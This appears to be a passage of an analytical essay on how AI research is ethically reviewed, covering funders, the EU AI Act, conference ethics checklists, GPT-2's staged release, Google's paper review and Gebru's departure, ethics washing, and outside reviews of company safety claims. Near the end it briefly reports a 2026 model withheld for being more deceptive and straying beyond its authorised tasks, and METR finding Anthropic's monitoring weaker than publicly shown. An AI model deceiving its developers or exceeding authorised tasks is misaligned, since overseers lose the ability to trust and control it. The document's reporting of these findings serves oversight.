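It is doubtful whether researchers can be trusted with this. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*, studied 4,936 proposals that had received conditions. Experts found more than twice as many issues as the applicants had, and more than three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering, the group that included information science. The sample exaggerates the gap because it left out proposals that experts had cleared, where applicants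 had either handled the issues properly or had none. But thousands of applicants to some of Europe's most competitive schemes missed issues that the experts noticed.

The lighter procedure saves work, and the Commission says it knows of no increase in incidents. It also admits that it can't judge the quality of the appraisals, because it doesn't monitor them. Without monitoring, it is unlikely to hear about most of their failures.

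### What the EU AI Act leaves to others

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates products, and it exempts most research in two ways. It does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Both companies and universities can use the second exemption, so a laboratory building a commercial model does not need an ethics committee's approval under the Act.

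The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, developers must get a public authority to approve their test plan. They generally need participants' informed consent and must finish within six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. The authority is a market regulator rather than an ethics committee, but the Act leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require.

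The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. It appears to leave both research exemptions unchanged, but it changes the rules on real-world testing. According to the European Parliament's summary, such testing should now be possible for high-risk AI in another group of regulated products, including cars and aircraft. The regulation also postpones the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2026.

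### From a university project to a start-up

Suppose a European university wins Horizon Europe money for a stress sensor like the one at Stanford. The applicants declare that the project uses AI, human participants and personal data, and they explain how an employer might misuse the results. The experts ask for an independent ethics adviser, and the grant agreement makes that request binding. The AI Act doesn't apply while the team tests the sensor on volunteers in a laboratory, but data protection law does.

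Two of the researchers then decide to sell the sensor and start a company with private investment. They can no longer rely on the exemption for purely scientific work. The exemption for development before release still covers their laboratory work, but it no longer applies once they test the product in a real office. The requirement for an ethics adviser applied to the activities in the grant, so it doesn't apply to the company.

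If the founders sell to employers, they face a much stronger restriction than a funder's condition. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines on the ban, the Commission says the exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work, which weakens any argument by the company that stress isn't an emotion.

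If the founders sell to people who want to track their own moods at home, the product would probably count as high-risk. The company would eventually have to manage its risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. As of December 2026, however, the Omnibus has postponed those duties, and the founders are no longer subject to the funder's review.

### Can developers avoid review by using other money?

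One objection to relying on funders is that the most influential developers don't need their grants. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) announced seed grants for 29 of the 272 teams that had applied, totaling $2.17 million, or about $75,000 each. A company that trains large commercial models would not submit to a review panel for a grant of that size.

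Supporters can reply that the condition takes little work, comes early and needs no new law. Stanford's version does seem to take applicants little effort. One engineer described sitting down with colleagues for two hours to think of bad ways to use their technology, and no interviewee wanted a shorter statement. But Bernstein and colleagues expect that a panel facing hundreds of proposals would need staff or junior researchers to filter out the low-risk ones first. The Commission has no estimate of the burden for Horizon Europe. The condition does come earlier than the ethics statements that conferences such as NeurIPS have asked for with finished papers. Stanford needed only one institute's agreement, though the EU put its condition into legislation.

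The reply is a good reason for funders to require review, but it doesn't answer the objection. Bernstein and colleagues come close to conceding this when they argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can still pursue a project with other funding. A team with a dangerous project can do the same. If every funder adopted the condition, academics would find it much harder to avoid, and the panels would have to defend their decisions as real limits on what scholars may study. Bernstein and colleagues accept that wider adoption would raise this problem, and suggest that panels publish the principles they apply.

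Private money can also come with a review requirement. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty*, the institute draws on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and industry partners as well as government grants, and it still requires its researchers to complete the review. An investor could require the same of a start-up, but a founder with several offers would probably choose an investor who didn't. Competition therefore undermines this condition much as it undermines voluntary review.

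## Review by conferences and companies

Researchers who don't need a grant still want to publish, so a leading conference can impose conditions on them when a funder can't. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking every author about societal harm. Companies have more power over their own researchers than conferences do, because they decide which papers staff may publish and which models to release.

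### From impact statements to a checklist

For the 2020 conference, NeurIPS told authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. Authors could write that the question didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and 10% of papers effectively opted out. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Judging by their choice of words, authors wrote more about benefits than harms, which is unsurprising given that their readers were deciding whether to accept the papers.

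Authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, and in 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One question was whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society, and authors could answer no. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found such a discussion in only 32.9% of that year's papers. Of 231 discussions they sampled at random, 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five discussions described one that the authors had already put into practice. Making the statement compulsory clearly affected whether authors wrote anything, but it's much less clear that it made them think harder.

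Authors do not always fill in checklists carefully. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were poor, often because they were very short or blank. Some of those papers may have had no risks worth discussing, but that would not account for the 6% of checklists in which the answers contradicted each other.

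### What happens to a flagged paper

The NeurIPS (2026) rules for the main track still require the checklist but not a separate impact section. NeurIPS also lets its ordinary reviewers flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on it, and the authors can respond. The ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

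The NeurIPS code of ethics rules out work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also says that people who build datasets about real people should ask for consent or explain why they couldn't. The developer with five million scraped portraits would therefore have to explain the lack of consent to the conference, but only after training the model. NeurIPS would also allow the developer to post the paper online before the acceptance decision. Rejection would deny the developer some prestige but would not change the model.

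Rejection on ethical grounds is unlikely. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* reports that in 2020, ethics advisers assessed 13 NeurIPS papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. The next year, it sent every flagged paper for ethics review, whatever its technical merit. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one paper and conditionally accepted eight, all of which eventually got in. They described the process as educational and said they didn't want to police submissions.

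At NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, reviewers and area chairs flagged about 150 papers for ethics review. The chairs accepted seven of them conditionally and later rejected one of the seven (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*). At NeurIPS 2023, reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023). In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS still describes rejection for gross violations of its code as rare (NeurIPS, 2026).

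Which papers get flagged depends heavily on who reviews them. In 2021 the organisers sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. In about a quarter of cases where two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed on whether it raised any ethical issue. Some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers on generating faces and voices, which the chairs found late in the process with a keyword search. Green and colleagues found the same inconsistency among American IRBs, and the conference reviewers had less time and vaguer rules.

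### Researchers' objections

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the first impact statements. The survey was open to anyone who saw it, so it can't show how common each view was, but it records the objections well. Theorists said their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified, or resented an addition to an already heavy workload.

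The reply to the complaint about speculation is that researchers know better than most people what their methods can do and where they fail. This is persuasive for researchers who work on facial recognition, who can easily foresee its use by police, but weak for those who prove theorems about optimisation. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* also concedes that asking computer scientists to assess social consequences on their own may trivialise the subject. The vast majority of respondents who submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, which suggests that the burden is small but also that the statement may get very little thought.

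The hardest objection to answer is that conference review comes after the work is done. The NeurIPS chairs replied in 2021 that they sent even weak papers for ethics review because authors could use the comments in later versions.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested whether authors address the ethics concerns that reviewers raise. They used ICLR, an AI conference that publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews. They found 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged, traced 446 of them to later public versions, and compared each version with the original concern.

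| What changed in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of limitations | 153 |
| Procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the methods and procedures that had raised the concern. Some made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. A researcher told Nishi and colleagues in an interview that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

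The figure probably makes ethics review look somewhat worse than it is. Many flags are mistaken, so some authors had nothing to fix, and the study couldn't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 teams that changed their research may have done so for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before the full paper exists. Early review would make a conference work more like Stanford's funding panel, if researchers were willing to commit to a conference that early.

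### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Prepublication review can apply to models as well as papers. The timing matters less for models, because withholding a finished model can still prevent its misuse. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse.

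Many researchers objected to the secrecy because they couldn't check OpenAI's claims about the model's abilities or dangers, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that people had learned to distrust photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way if the technology was widely available. He also argued that secrecy would mostly hinder academics, since a well-funded propagandist could build a similar model.

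OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 while outside researchers studied the risks. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own replica of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

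Each side could claim that the outcome supported it. The delay gave outsiders nine months to study the risks, and the widespread misuse that people feared didn't happen, but nobody can tell whether the delay helped prevent it. The replica shows that one company can delay access only briefly when others can afford to copy its work. OpenAI also made every decision itself, including when to treat the danger as past.

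### A model withheld in 2026

OpenAI was still making this kind of decision itself in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI's concern this time was the model's own behaviour, rather than what people would do with a model, as in 2019.

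The decision shows that a company's internal checks can stop a commercially important product. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and chose to act on the results, so it could have chosen to ignore them. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Google's council and its "sensitive topics" review

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness. The council could only advise, and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met, and said that it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

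Google's internal review lasted longer and had more power. Reuters described it in December 2020 in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. Google already checked papers before publication, for trade secrets among other things. That year it added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters reported at least three cases in which Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, which YouTube uses to choose videos.

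### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In autumn 2020 she and several colleagues, inside and outside Google, submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) to an academic conference on fairness. The paper warns that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training data and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google had used such a model, BERT, in its search engine since 2019.

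Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff that he later made public. He wrote that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that reviewers found it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, including being told the names of everyone who had given feedback, and Google declined them and accepted her resignation.

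Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. By her account, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and wouldn't explain who had objected or how they had decided. She replied that she would take her name off if Google answered her questions, and would otherwise discuss a leaving date after her holiday. Google ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minorities.

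Other Google researchers doubted that the company normally enforced the rule. Nicolas Le Roux wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference accepted the paper and the authors published it in March 2021. Its acceptance suggests that the paper met the field's ordinary standard, though it doesn't refute Google's criticisms, since peer reviewers also miss things.

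An employer has legitimate reasons to check papers, because a researcher can reveal a trade secret or get the facts wrong under the company's name. Google's process was flawed because the same reviewers could protect the public from harmful research and Google from embarrassing research, and an author couldn't tell which they were doing. The reviewers also had more control over criticism of large language models than over the models themselves. The dispute didn't slow Google's work on the technology, but two leaders of its ethics team, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

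Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 company researchers for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. They found that ties to product teams and a culture of speed influenced whether researchers considered societal harm at all, and that many lacked adequate support for doing so.

### The ethics-washing critique

Episodes like these led critics to accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using ethics boards or statements to look responsible or avoid regulation. Ben Wagner made an early version of the argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), where he argued that companies prefer ethical commitments to laws because they can choose, interpret and drop them without penalty. If politicians accept these commitments as a substitute for laws, he argued, the public gets no enforceable rules and little ethical conduct. Rodrigo Ochigame argued in *The Invention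 of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies had funded academic work on AI ethics partly to prevent legal restrictions.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, complained in 2019 that industry members had got the group to delete its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

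The critique is right about the incentives, but its prediction about regulation was only partly correct. The EU later passed the AI Act, which bans some forms of social scoring, so the guidelines didn't prevent a law there, but the Act doesn't cover military systems. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepts much of the criticism but warns against dismissing ethics altogether, because people need moral argument to judge laws as well as companies.

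Another reply is that even a weak board sometimes changes a decision. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. A year later the board advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of a drone armed with a Taser. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

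### The power to advise, publish or veto

Axon's board could only advise, but it could also publish its reports, and its members could resign publicly. This gave the company a reason not to ignore them. Google's council also had well-known members, but it never gave any advice. Publishing reports works best when the company cares what their readers think of it, and the effect can wear off. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

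A committee with a veto doesn't have to rely on embarrassing the company, but it matters a great deal who holds the veto. OpenAI said in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a model's release over safety concerns, but the committee's members are directors of the organisation releasing the model. China's company committees have a veto by law, though the company appoints them. Google's internal reviewers had something close to a veto over papers, and the Gebru dispute shows how an employer can use that power against people who study harm. Giving a review board a veto therefore helps the public only if its members can safely disagree with management and have to give reasons for their decisions.

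### What an outside reviewer could tell about Anthropic

Companies can also ask outsiders to check their safety claims. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report covers three dangers: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

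METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* appeared on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

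METR could not establish that the models were safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement with Anthropic will also soon be out of date, because it rests mostly on the limits of models that the company is trying to improve.

Earlier reviews suggest that this kind of criticism can at least improve the reasoning a company publishes. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, that an Anthropic report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR has no power to hold back a model, and it published the October review about three months after the date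 Anthropic's claim applied to. An ethics review committee with the power to refuse would have had to decide before release, with the same incomplete evidence.
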